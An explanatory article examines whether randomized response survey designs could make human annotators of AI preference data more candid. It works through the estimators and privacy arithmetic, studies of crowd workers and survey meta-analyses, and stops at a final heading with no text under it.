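# Can randomized answers make AI preference annotators more honest?

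## How preference judgments are collected and how randomized answers protect them

In preference annotation, a person paid or recruited for the task, called an annotator, reads two AI replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The requester, the company or researcher who commissions the work, uses thousands of these picks to train chatbots. The picks are useful only if annotators report what they think, but an annotator who suspects that the requester favours one kind of reply has a reason to pick that kind.

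Survey researchers face a similar difficulty when they ask about drug use, tax fraud or racial prejudice. Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed letting chance, with known probabilities, partly decide each recorded answer. Nobody can then be certain of a person's opinion from a single answer, but researchers can still estimate how common the opinion is in the whole group. Whether this method could make preference judgments more honest depends partly on how a judgment gets from the annotator to the model and who sees it along the way.

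### From a comparison to a reward model

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, compare preference annotation with web surveys, which look much the same on screen. In both, a person sees a question with a closed set of answers, about either a fact (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or an opinion (which reply is more helpful?). But a survey respondent answers many different questions and then finishes, while an annotator judges the same kind of item repeatedly and often chooses when to stop. Researchers also use surveys to estimate shares of a population, such as the share without health insurance, whereas annotations are used to train models to predict judgments on items that no annotator has seen.

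The usual link between individual picks and such a pattern is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives every reply a score r and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(annotator picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Replies with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives reply A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs this score. For each recorded judgment, developers adjust the network to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

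Dishonest picks therefore affect the scores. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators truly prefer reply A to reply B, but 90 pick A because some think the requester wants them to. The formula turns a 70% share into a lead of 0.85 and a 90% share into one of 2.20. Training then rewards the chatbot for whatever distinguishes A from B far more strongly than the annotators' own opinions justify.

The requester usually receives each judgment with an identifier for the annotator, and quality control relies on that link. Eckman and colleagues describe projects that admit only workers who pass an initial quiz, or who do well on test items with known answers mixed in with the real ones. The requester, who pays the annotators and is the person most likely to read their opinions, can also use the link to reject their work or stop offering them more.

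### Why a recorded judgment can differ from the real one

Social desirability bias is the error that arises when people give the answer they expect others to approve of. Krumpal (2011), in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, writes a recorded answer as the sum of a true value, a bias and a random error. Hiring more annotators will not remove the bias, because only the random errors cancel as answers accumulate.

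Self-censorship is a related idea with several definitions. Heterodox Academy, an American association that promotes open inquiry in universities, cites a 2005 definition by Hayes, Glynn and Shanahan: withholding one's true opinion from an audience one believes disagrees. *Self-Censorship Orientation*, by Sharvit, Bar-Tal and colleagues, includes any voluntary withholding of information where no formal obstacle exists. For annotators, the useful definition is knowingly withholding or changing one's real judgment for fear of consequences or disapproval. It includes changing a judgment because many annotation tasks have no "skip" or "don't know" button, so an annotator who wants to hide a preference for one reply has to pick the other.

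People do this for different reasons, and randomization affects some of them more than others. One is fear of sanctions. Krumpal lists job loss and prosecution among the consequences that survey respondents fear, and the equivalents for an annotator are rejected work and lost pay. Another is the wish to look good to other people, which psychologists call impression management. De Schrijver (2012), in *Sample Survey on Sensitive Topics*, illustrates the difference with a teenager whom a researcher asks about drinking. An honest yes may lead to punishment if the teenager's parents can hear it. Among friends that threat is gone, though society at large still disapproves of drinking.

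Annotators can also want to look good to themselves. Psychologists call it self-deception when someone sincerely gives an inflated, flattering answer. For example, an annotator who likes to think of herself as kind may sincerely believe that she prefers the gentler reply. Randomizing her answer with a coin toss can't help, because she isn't hiding a different judgment.

*Social Desirability Bias in Surveys* (Jann, Krumpal and Wolter, 2019) includes a study that bears on how much misreporting is deliberate. Henrik Andersen and Jochen Mayerl studied trainee teachers in Germany who rated their own suitability for the job. The trainees gave socially desirable answers faster when the trait in question was good and slower when it was bad. Andersen and Mayerl take this as a sign that people claim good traits automatically but deny bad ones deliberately. Response time is only an indirect measure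 of what people are thinking, but if this interpretation is right, randomization can help more when people are hiding bad traits than when they are claiming good ones.

Krumpal reports a model by Volker Stocké in which social desirability bias requires three conditions together: a person wants approval, sees some chance of a bad reaction because privacy is lacking, and believes that one answer would be received differently from the other. Removing any one condition should therefore remove the bias, and Stocké found the predicted pattern in a survey of racial attitudes. Randomized response addresses the second condition by adding privacy, without changing the wish for approval.

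### Warner's design, rewritten for a pair of replies

In most surveys on sensitive topics, such as drug use, the safe answer is "no". When annotators choose between two AI replies, the safe answer is whichever reply the requester seems to favour, and that can change from one pair to the next. Suppose a user shares a business plan and asks for an opinion. One reply, the frank reply, warns that the plan will probably lose money. The other, the approved reply, praises the plan and suggests small changes, which the requester's guidelines appear to favour because they stress warmth. Annotators who prefer the frank reply may have a reason to hide their preference, but those who prefer the approved reply do not.

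Warner's original procedure used a spinner, and it carries over directly:

1. The requester gives every annotator an identical spinner that points to "frank" with probability p and to "approved" with probability 1 − p.
2. The annotator spins it where nobody else can see.
3. The annotator says "yes" if the spinner points to the reply he or she prefers and "no" if it does not, without revealing where it pointed.

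A "yes" can come from someone who prefers the frank reply and spun "frank", or from someone who prefers the approved reply and spun "approved". Warner also described a mathematically equivalent version in which the spinner tells the person to make a true statement with probability p and a false one otherwise. For a pair of replies, the annotator then names the preferred reply with probability p and the other one with probability 1 − p. This version is simpler to work with, and p can be called the keep probability, the chance that the recorded answer is the annotator's own. Warner noted that the two versions might feel quite different to the people using them. The equivalent version sometimes requires an annotator to name the reply he likes less, while the original never has him name a reply.

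We can use simple algebra to calculate π, the share of annotators who truly prefer the frank reply, from λ, the share whose recorded answer is "frank". Recorded "frank" answers come from annotators who prefer the frank reply and whose answers were not reversed, and from annotators who prefer the approved reply and whose answers were randomly reversed.

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) = (2p − 1)π + (1 − p)

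Solving for π gives the estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Suppose 1,000 annotators judge the business-plan pair with p = 0.75, and 400 of the recorded answers favor the frank reply. The estimated share who truly prefer the frank reply is then π = (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (1.50 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30, or 30%. The expected counts match this estimate. Of the 300 people who prefer the frank reply, about 225 keep their answer, and randomization switches the answers of about 175 of the 700 who prefer the approved reply, for a total of 400.

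The correction also affects the reward model. If a developer used the raw 40% in the Bradley–Terry formula, the approved reply would lead by only 0.41, about half the 0.85 implied by the corrected 30%.

At p = 1 the procedure is direct questioning. At p = 0.5 the recorded answer is pure noise and the estimator divides by zero. Warner observed that as p falls from 1 towards 0.5, the procedure requires less cooperation from the person answering, but the person asking needs more answers for the same precision. The derivation assumes that people follow the instructions and answer truthfully once chance protects them. With p = 0.75, even a group in which nobody preferred the frank reply should produce about 25% "frank" answers. A recorded share well below that would make the estimate negative and, in a large sample, suggests that some people are ignoring the spinner.

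### Forced response, unrelated questions and the crosswise model

Forced response, a later design that Robert Boruch introduced in 1971, randomly assigns some people to give a fixed answer whatever the truth. De Schrijver describes a version with two dice, in which a total of 2, 3 or 4 means "yes", 11 or 12 means "no", and 5 to 10 means an honest answer. To compare two replies, an annotator would pick the frank reply on a roll of 2 to 4, the approved reply on 11 or 12, and the reply they prefer on 5 to 10. These outcomes have probabilities 1/6, 1/12 and 3/4, so the expected share of frank picks is λ = 1/6 + (3/4)π, where π is the share of annotators who prefer the frank reply. Therefore π = (λ − 1/6) / (3/4).

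Coin tosses can also randomize the answers. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) introduces the subject with a version in which a person tosses a fair coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, a second toss decides the answer. Someone who prefers the frank reply then records "frank" three times in four, and someone who prefers the approved reply records "frank" one time in four, exactly as in Warner's design with p = 0.75.

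Simpler schemes force answers in one direction only. De Schrijver gives a classroom example in which 100 students each toss a coin and raise a hand if it lands heads or if the sensitive description applies to them. If 53 hands go up, chance accounts for about 50, and the other 3 come from the 50 or so students who tossed tails, an estimate of 6%. Anyone who keeps a hand down has therefore certainly answered "no". That does little harm when everybody agrees that "no" is the safe answer. It is riskier with a preference pair, because the requester would have to know in advance which reply annotators think is safe to choose. If annotators read the guidelines differently than the requester expected, the scheme would expose the people it was supposed to protect. Forcing answers in both directions protects annotators whichever reply they consider safe.

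The unrelated-question variant replaces the fixed answer with a harmless question, so that nobody has to say anything false. With probability p, an annotator says which reply they prefer. Otherwise, they pick the frank reply if their birthday is in August and the approved reply if it is not. When the requester knows the share c of people to whom the harmless fact applies (about 8.5% for August), *Randomized Response Techniques* (2023) gives the estimator as π = (λ − (1 − p)c) / p. If c is unknown, the requester needs two separate samples with different values of p.

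*Two new models for survey sampling with sensitive characteristic* (Yu, Tian and Tang, 2008) introduced the crosswise model, which needs no dice or coins. The annotator reads two statements, such as "I prefer the frank reply" and "my mother's birthday is in January or February", and reports only whether their answers to the two are the same or different. *The Crosswise Model for Surveys on Sensitive Topics* (Gregori, De Jong and Pieters, 2024) gives the estimator, which subtracts δ, the share of people for whom the harmless statement is true, from the share who answer "different", then divides by 1 − 2δ. With δ = 1/6, the arithmetic matches Warner's with p = 5/6. Neither answer looks safer than the other, which could help with annotators who try to guess what the requester wants.

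Birthdays work better for randomizing the answer to a single survey question than for randomizing many annotations. Gregori and colleagues warn that people may fear the researcher can look the birthday up, or can piece together their real answers when several questions rely on similar harmless facts. The problem is serious for an annotator who judges hundreds of pairs. A mother's birthday is the same for every pair, so it would reverse either all of the annotator's answers or none of them, and a requester who discovered it could recover every real answer. Annotation therefore needs fresh randomness for each pair.

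### How much one answer reveals

Computer scientists measure this protection with local differential privacy. A procedure satisfies it at level ε if no recorded answer is more than e^ε times as likely under one opinion a person might hold as under any other. A smaller ε means more protection. In Warner's design, a recorded "frank" has probability p if the annotator prefers the frank reply and 1 − p if not, so the ratio is p / (1 − p). Setting this ratio equal to e^ε gives p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε), the form that Fioretto and colleagues use. With p = 0.75, the ratio is 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.10.

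That factor of 3 limits what a requester can learn about an annotator. If a requester knows that 30% of annotators prefer the frank reply, the odds that a given annotator prefers it are 30 to 70 before the requester sees their answer. A recorded answer of "frank" triples those odds to 90 to 70. This raises the probability from 30% to 56%, which is hardly enough to accuse the annotator of preferring the frank reply.

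Holohan, Leith and Mason (2016), in *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response*, state the condition for any procedure with two possible answers, so the other variants can be compared on the same scale. The table applies it to the settings above, again with 1,000 annotators, 300 of whom truly prefer the frank reply. For the crosswise model, "different" replaces "frank".

| Design | Expected "frank" records | Share of those who truly prefer the frank reply | ε |
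|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, p = 0.75 | 400 | 56% | 1.10 |
| Crosswise, January or February birthday | 367 | 68% | 1.61 |
| Forced response with two dice | 392 | 70% | 2.30 |
| Unrelated question, August birthday, p = 0.75 | 246 | 94% | 3.59 |

The unrelated question protects annotators poorly here because August birthdays are rare, so almost everyone recorded as choosing the frank reply actually preferred it. Asking about a harmless fact that holds for about half of people would protect annotators much better. The settings matter at least as much as the choice of variant, and a requester can tune any of these designs to be more or less protective.

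These figures all apply to a single answer. Fioretto and colleagues show that when the same person gives several answers, the values of ε add up. Two judgments at ln 3 each allow a factor of up to 9, and ten allow a factor of about 59,000. If an annotator prefers the frank reply in every one of 20 similar pairs and p = 0.75, the record will show about 15 frank choices, against about 5 for a colleague who always prefers the approved reply. The requester cannot be sure about any single pair but can easily tell the two people apart. Randomization therefore protects an annotator who worries about a reputation for being difficult much less than one who worries about a single awkward judgment, unless the requester also limits how many related pairs each person judges or stores the answers without names.

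### Who does the randomizing

Judgments can be randomized with the same p in three ways. The annotator can toss the coin, as in Warner's survey, and enter only the randomized answer. The annotation software can take the real judgment and flip it with probability 1 − p before storing it. Or the requester can collect the real judgments and flip some of them afterwards. All three produce the same kind of dataset and use the same estimator, but only the first two hide the real judgment from the requester.

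When annotators toss their own coins, they can see that the requester never receives their real judgment. But they must carry out the procedure themselves and sometimes enter the reply they like less. Software can do the randomizing instead. *Randomized Response Techniques* describes an electronic spinner by Zapata and colleagues in which the user presses a red or green button according to his or her true status, and the program produces the randomized response. Annotators could likewise click the reply they prefer every time. To meet the strict definition of local privacy, the program must randomize the answer before it leaves the annotator's side, for instance in the browser. If the program runs on the requester's server, annotators have to trust the requester that nobody keeps the original click.

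In what Fioretto and colleagues call the central model, a trusted curator holds the raw data and flips answers after collecting them. This can protect annotators from outsiders who later study a published dataset or the finished reward model, and it generally needs less noise for a given level of privacy than having each annotator add noise separately. But the requester has already read the real judgments, with names or account numbers attached, and can still reject the work of anyone who picked the frank reply. An annotator who fears the requester therefore has no more reason to be candid than under direct questioning.

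## Studies of annotators: do they hold back their real judgments?

Some annotators have told interviewers that they follow rules they disagree with because they need the money. Researchers don't know how often this happens when people compare AI replies, because measuring it would require learning what annotators privately think as well as what they record. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with preference judgments, lists as an open question whether professional crowd workers follow their instructions or their own values.

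### How far annotation resembles a survey

Psychologists who study surveys divide answering into four steps. A person understands the question, searches memory, combines what comes to mind into an answer, and fits that answer to the options. At the last step, people sometimes change a true answer to avoid revealing something sensitive. Eckman and colleagues argue that annotators follow much the same process and are likely to make errors at the same steps.

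Annotation differs most from surveys in how much an answer reveals about the person giving it. Surveys usually ask people about themselves, but most annotation tasks ask them to judge something else, such as a photo or a news article. Calling a tweet hateful reveals much less than admitting to tax fraud. Preference judgments lie somewhere in between because, as Eckman and colleagues point out, they often aim to capture personal opinions. An annotator who picks a reply that mocks a religion reveals something about herself, but she can always say that the reply was better written. Since she already has some deniability, randomization may add less than it does in a survey on drug use.

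Eckman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues reported that some crowd workers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy. Those workers evidently did not trust requesters with personal details, but lying about one's age is very different from misreporting which of two replies one prefers.

### Following rules they disagree with

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine Americans who annotate on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first half of each interview, which lasted about 45 minutes, the annotators described their experience of crowd work. In the second half, they shared their screens and talked through how they decided whether tweets were hate speech. All nine worked mainly for the money, and most put the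 requester's instructions ahead of their own opinions.

One woman said that requesters usually set rules for what counts as hate speech: "Do I think it's always hate speech? No, but uh, you follow the rules." She added that annotators who don't follow them may have their work rejected or get no more work from that requester. A man said that "being subjective is a big no-no for me" because many requesters withhold payment over subjective criteria.

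Not everybody gave in. The woman who follows the rules also said that she sometimes puts her own values first, and that this is worth the trouble it gets her into. A man in his sixties with more than four years on the platform felt that his standing there gave him some power to take his own position. He assumed that requesters were paying partly for his experience, and he dropped tasks that conflicted with his values. Randomization cannot recover the judgments of annotators who quit a task, because they never submit any.

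The annotators who followed the rules may not have been dishonest. If a requester asks whether a tweet is hateful under a given definition, the correct answer is the one that fits the definition, even if the annotator disagrees with it. One interviewee said he would use the requester's definition of hate speech if the instructions gave one, and his own if they didn't. The problem is when a requester wants personal preferences, but annotators used to tasks with set definitions assume there is an official answer to guess.

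Hettiachchi and colleagues also had 109 annotators judge 30 tweets each and compared their judgments with experts'. Annotators who scored higher on a questionnaire scale for moral integrity, which measures how much people want their actions to match their principles, agreed less with the experts (a correlation of −0.61). They argue that matching the experts required people to suppress their values. A simpler explanation is that high scorers sincerely had a broader idea of hate speech. They marked more tweets as hateful, and the experts had put 90 of the 140 tweets in the "not hateful" group, so a broader idea would have led to more disagreement. The correlation therefore does not show that the other annotators held anything back.

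Complaints like those in the interviews are common. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It uses the term "performative alignment" for cases where workers, especially in poorer countries, suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants because they might not be paid otherwise. The review groups papers by theme and doesn't estimate how many annotators do this or how many judgments it changes.

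In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of two advertisements, one for a job and one for beauty products, and to explain how their own identity had shaped each rating. Some gave very short or irrelevant explanations, which the researchers interpret as a choice to withdraw from a personal and demanding task. Privacy came up in follow-up interviews with five of the workers. One woman said sharing intimate information had made her uncomfortable until she was reassured that Prolific, the recruitment platform, would not share her data. A man found it easier to type his details alone at a computer.

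These remarks suggest that assurances can make annotators more forthcoming. But the woman was uneasy about describing herself, which ordinary preference tasks don't require. The researchers also gave everyone the same level of privacy, so nobody knows whether either person would have rated the advertisements differently with less privacy.

### Inconsistent answers and dishonest ones

There is much more data on a different problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded preferences are not preferences at all. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgments.) They draw on Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many Americans gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. People who have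 no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two public datasets in which people score items from 0 to 100. People score chatbot replies in PRISM and how harmful a user's request is in PluriHarms. The researchers used a language model to measure how close in meaning different items were, then picked out similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a gap of 15 points or more between the two scores as inconsistent.

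In PRISM, 136 of 683 such comparisons (20%) were inconsistent. In 44 of these, the prompt and reply were identical both times. One annotator scored the same friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes and 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot, for instance by finding a neutral answer about a celebrity balanced one day and evasive the next. Four looked like task mistakes, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. Their classification had no category for deliberate misreporting, so it could not have detected any.

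The PluriHarms figure is higher, at 36% of 673 comparisons, but harder to interpret because only three of the seven pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. In the other four, one request was more harmful than the other. For the three equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another version of the same request.

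The errors did not cancel out. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. In their analysis, the 13 points is the gap between the two halves, although their abstract presents it as the shift that filtering produces. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Part of the gap might come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

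Inconsistent answers are not evidence of dishonesty, since an honest annotator's opinion can depend on mood or wording. An annotator who always picks the warmer reply because she thinks the requester wants it will look consistent, so removing inconsistent people could leave a dataset with a larger share of annotators like her. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering produces better reward models.

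Sincere answers can also shift for reasons unrelated to the annotator's opinions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of the same task, using the same 3,000 tweets. Annotators who saw the options for hate speech and offensive language on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who judged all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language marked 33.5%, though the layout gave them no new reason to hide their judgments.

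Stress might have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer different replies, such as more emotionally validating ones. Their model gives each reply a score that depends on the annotator's state, then averages the resulting choices over all the states in the data. Suppose annotators pick the more comforting of two replies 50% of the time when rested and 70% of the time when strained. If 40% of judgments come from strained annotators, the comforting reply gets 58% of the picks, and buying more judgments with the same mix doesn't change that. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data on annotators, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content.

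### What deniability could and could not fix

Randomized response is best suited to annotators who fear consequences, such as losing pay. But it can work only if the requester also stops rejecting work for favouring the frank reply. At a keep probability of 0.75, an annotator who sincerely prefers the approved reply has a one-in-four chance of recording "frank". If "frank" answers cost her money, randomization exposes her to a penalty she would have avoided under direct questioning, so she would have good reason to ignore the spinner and enter the approved reply every time.

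Randomized answers are less certain to help when annotators hold back because they want to look good. Deniability could help an annotator who worries about what the requester's staff will think of him, but some of the discomfort annotators describe is with themselves. One woman in the study by Arzberger and colleagues felt guilty about admitting that she had been privileged because of her skin colour. Crowd workers also rarely meet the people who read their answers, so they may care less about impressing them than survey respondents care about impressing an interviewer in front of them.

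Randomizing answers doesn't help when annotators are following guidelines instead of giving their own opinions. One interviewee told Hettiachchi and colleagues that requesters "are not looking for my opinion" and that she didn't want to spoil anyone's dataset. She had nothing to hide, so if given a spinner she would still apply the requester's standard, and the spinner would only add noise. Clearer instructions might change her answers. A requester who wants personal preferences can say so and explain that no official answer exists.

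Annotators might also misreport their preferences to steer the model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people with different preferences compare replies, a standard reward model ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Voting theorists have long known that people can sometimes get a result they prefer under this rule by misreporting.

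Suppose that 100 annotators compare three replies. Sixty of them rank B first, A second and C last, and the other 40 rank A first, B second and C last. If all of them are honest, B wins. But the 40 who like A best can pretend to prefer the poor reply C to its rival B:

| Reply | Average share of picks if all are honest | Average share if 40 misreport on B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
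| C | 0% | 20% |

Reply A now comes first, although 60% of annotators prefer B to it. Randomization does not remove the incentive to misreport. With p = 0.75, the expected averages for A and B become 60% and 55%, so A still comes first, and correcting for the noise restores the 70% and 60%. If anything, randomization makes this kind of misreporting safer, because the requester can no longer identify the annotators who claimed to prefer C.

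Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an incentive to misreport exists, but they do not report anyone acting on it. To exploit it, annotators would need a fair idea of how others will vote and enough allies to change the result, and most paid annotators have neither. Some do care about what the model learns, though. One of the nine interviewees wanted to train hate speech filters to allow some leeway for unintentionally offensive remarks. That was apparently her sincere view, but an annotator with the same aim could exaggerate.

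Finally, an annotator may have no preference, in which case deniability cannot bring out a hidden one. A "don't know" button would let such annotators say so, but in an experiment Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3% of the annotators offered one chose it, and the overall distribution of answers did not change. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the same question twice, which works better under direct questioning than under randomized response. At p = 0.75, someone with a firm preference would record two different answers 37.5% of the time, so a mismatch would be only weak evidence that the annotator has no preference.

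### Which pairs are sensitive, and how to test them

Annotators have a reason to hide a preference when they expect one choice to be received worse than the other, as in Stocké's model of survey answers. Politics, religion, sex and group stereotypes are obvious places to look for hidden preferences, but a sensitive topic alone doesn't create that expectation. An annotator has nothing to fear in choosing between two equally neutral replies about abortion that differ only in length. An annotator who has read the guidelines, however, may worry about choosing between a frank reply to a business plan and the approved one. A requester could check for this by asking a sample of annotators which reply they think the company favours, without asking which they prefer themselves.

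For some of these topics, the form of the task may already reduce the bias. Social scientists often study prejudice with factorial surveys, in which people judge short descriptions of imaginary cases. Researchers vary several details at once, such as a job applicant's education, race and political party, and calculate how much each one affects the ratings. Participants don't have to say what they think of a group, and the mixture of details helps to hide what the study is about. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that this design reduces social desirability bias.

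They also ran four such surveys themselves, each with about 500 people who rated up to eight cases. In one, Germans rated how close they could imagine being to a described person, on a scale from "should not come to Germany" to "family member". They gave lower ratings to Muslims, to people from mainly Muslim countries, and above all to the unemployed. Evidently many people will reveal such prejudices when they judge concrete cases. But Weeber and colleagues did not put the same questions to people directly, so their results do not show how much more candid the method made people.

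Comparing two AI replies is also a judgment of a concrete case. When the replies differ in length, tone, accuracy and politics all at once, it is hard to infer the annotator's politics from the choice, and there may be little bias left for randomization to remove. The choice reveals more when the replies are alike except for one joke about women, or when the guidelines tell annotators exactly which quality to look for. Randomized response has the best chance of making a difference on those pairs, but many people may have no settled view on them. In PRISM, most of the inconsistencies on value-laden content came from preferences that annotators seemed to construct on the spot.

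Searches of the main preprint archive for computer science found no experiment that tested whether randomized response or changing annotators' privacy makes their preference judgments more honest, though one may exist elsewhere. Experiments that train models on randomly flipped judgments measure how well a model learns from noisy data, not annotators' honesty.

A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to direct questioning or randomized response, give both groups the same sensitive pairs, and compare the share who prefer the frank reply after correcting for the noise. They would need to keep the layout the same, since Kern and colleagues found that layout alone can move answers by several points. To do this, they could have the direct-questioning group use a spinner too, but record their real choice whatever it shows. They could also include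 ordinary pairs, on which neither reply looks safer, as a check. If randomization changes those answers as well, something other than candour is responsible.

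## Survey experiments comparing randomized and direct questions

Survey researchers have run many experiments comparing direct and randomized questions about cheating, theft and abortion. They assign people to one type of question or the other by chance, so both groups should contain about the same share of shoplifters. If 10% of the group asked directly admit to shoplifting and the corrected estimate for the other group is 16%, the difference is probably due to how the question was asked.

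Researchers usually don't know how many people in either group really stole something, so they can't check which figure is closer to the truth. They rely on the more-is-better assumption, which treats the method that yields more admissions as the more truthful one. This makes sense if people sometimes deny thefts they committed but hardly ever confess to thefts they didn't commit. For things people like to boast about, such as giving blood, researchers trust the lower figure instead.

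### The average effect

Experiments up to 2000 mostly favoured randomized response. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2005) pooled 32 of them, covering 226 sensitive questions on topics such as exam cheating, sex and crime. Randomized response did better on 168 of the questions by the more-is-better standard, which treats higher reported rates of sensitive behaviour as more accurate. Most of the studies used forced response or unrelated questions, and only one used Warner's original design. About two-thirds used convenience samples, such as psychology students.

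To combine questions with very different rates of admission, the researchers put each share on a probit scale. This converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 10% becomes −1.28 and 50% becomes 0. The effect of randomized response, d, is the difference between the two converted shares, with Φ⁻¹ standing for the conversion:

d = Φ⁻¹(share under randomized response) − Φ⁻¹(share under direct questioning)

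The average d was 0.28. It was 0.39 in comparisons with face-to-face interviews and 0.24 in comparisons with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. In percentages, the same d means a bigger change near the middle of the scale than near the ends:

| Share admitting under direct questioning | Randomized estimate if d = 0.24 (questionnaires) | If d = 0.28 (all methods) | If d = 0.39 (face-to-face interviews) |
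|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% | 16% | 19% |
| 30% | 39% | 40% | 45% |
| 50% | 59% | 61% | 65% |

Annotation on a screen resembles a questionnaire more than an interview, so 0.24 is the more relevant figure, but it is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.136, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.51, a range that includes zero. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues report it as significant at p = 0.04, but they used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement.

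The benefit grew with the sensitivity of the topic. Four staff members at Utrecht University rated each question's sensitivity from 0 (no temptation to give a flattering answer) to 4 (a researcher could hardly expect honesty). The average d was 0.01 at a rating of 0, 0.20 at a rating of 1 and 0.40 at a rating of 4. The figure for a rating of 0 is an extrapolation, since every topic was at least somewhat sensitive. Still, the trend suggests that randomizing judgments on harmless topics, such as two lasagne recipes, would waste a lot of data.

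### How much the results vary

Two of the older studies asked people whether they had ever taken something worth more than $50 from a shop. In 1982, Beldt, Daniel and Garcha found no sign that randomized response improved the estimate. In 1997, Wimbush and Dalton found that it did better than both interviews and questionnaires.

Such disagreements are too common for sampling error alone to explain. The variances that Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues report imply that true effects vary across comparisons with a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −0.35 and 0.91. For a behaviour that 10% of people admit when asked directly, randomized response could then give an estimate anywhere from 5% to 36%. It would give a lower estimate than direct questioning in roughly one comparison in five.

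The researchers tested whether the quality of each study, the topic, the randomizing device or the chance of having to answer the sensitive question explained the differences, but none did so significantly. They suspected that how well people understand the procedure matters, but few papers had reported that. They concluded that researchers did not yet have the method under adequate control.

The item count technique, a relative of randomized response, has the same weakness. It randomly assigns each person one of two lists and adds no noise to the answers. One group sees a short list of harmless statements, such as having used a taxi, and each person reports only how many apply to them. The other group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as having driven drunk. If the average count is 2.0 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, about 10% of people have driven drunk.

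*Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann, 2021) pooled 303 comparisons between item counts and direct questions from 89 papers, all of which relied on the more-is-better assumption or its reverse. On average, item counts did better, and the researchers found no sign that selective publication had inflated the result. Earlier figures from the project, presented in *Asking Sensitive Questions* (Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler, 2019), showed an average gain of 8.5 percentage points, but the researchers expected 95% of new results to fall anywhere between −11 and +28 points.

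A requester could adapt the technique by showing annotators five pairs of replies and asking how many times they preferred the franker one. The count wouldn't reveal which pairs they meant, so it would be much more useful for checking whether annotators are hiding something than for training a reward model.

### When researchers knew the true answers

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also pooled six studies in which researchers knew whether each participant had the sensitive trait, the kind of information found in police or medical files. All the participants had it, so every wrong answer was a false negative, meaning the participant denied having the trait. Under randomized response, 38% of answers were wrong, compared with 42% in face-to-face interviews, 46% in telephone interviews, 47% on paper questionnaires and 62% for questions on a computer.

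The evidence for this apparent advantage is thin. The telephone, questionnaire and computer figures come from one study each, and the 4-point advantage over face-to-face interviews is well within the margin of error. One of the six studies, by Horvitz, Shah and Simmons, had no direct-question group.

Of the other five studies, three found fewer wrong answers under randomized response than under direct questioning, and two found more. Lamb and Stem found 11% wrong answers under randomized response and 25% in interviews. Locander, Sudman and Bradburn found 20%, against 32% to 35% for three other methods. Van der Heijden and colleagues questioned people known to have committed benefit fraud, and found 51% and 54% for two randomized designs, 75% for interviews and 81% when people answered on a computer. Tracy and Fox found slightly more denials under randomized response (43% against 40%), and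 Kulka, Weeks and Folsom found many more (28% against 16%).

These studies are valuable because they don't rely on the more-is-better assumption. On balance they suggest that randomization gets some people to admit things they would otherwise deny, although more than a third still denied them. They can't show whether it also leads innocent people to confess, because they included no innocent people. A requester would need to know about both false denials and false confessions, since a false vote for the frank reply distorts a reward model as much as a false vote for the approved one.

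### The crosswise model and careless answers

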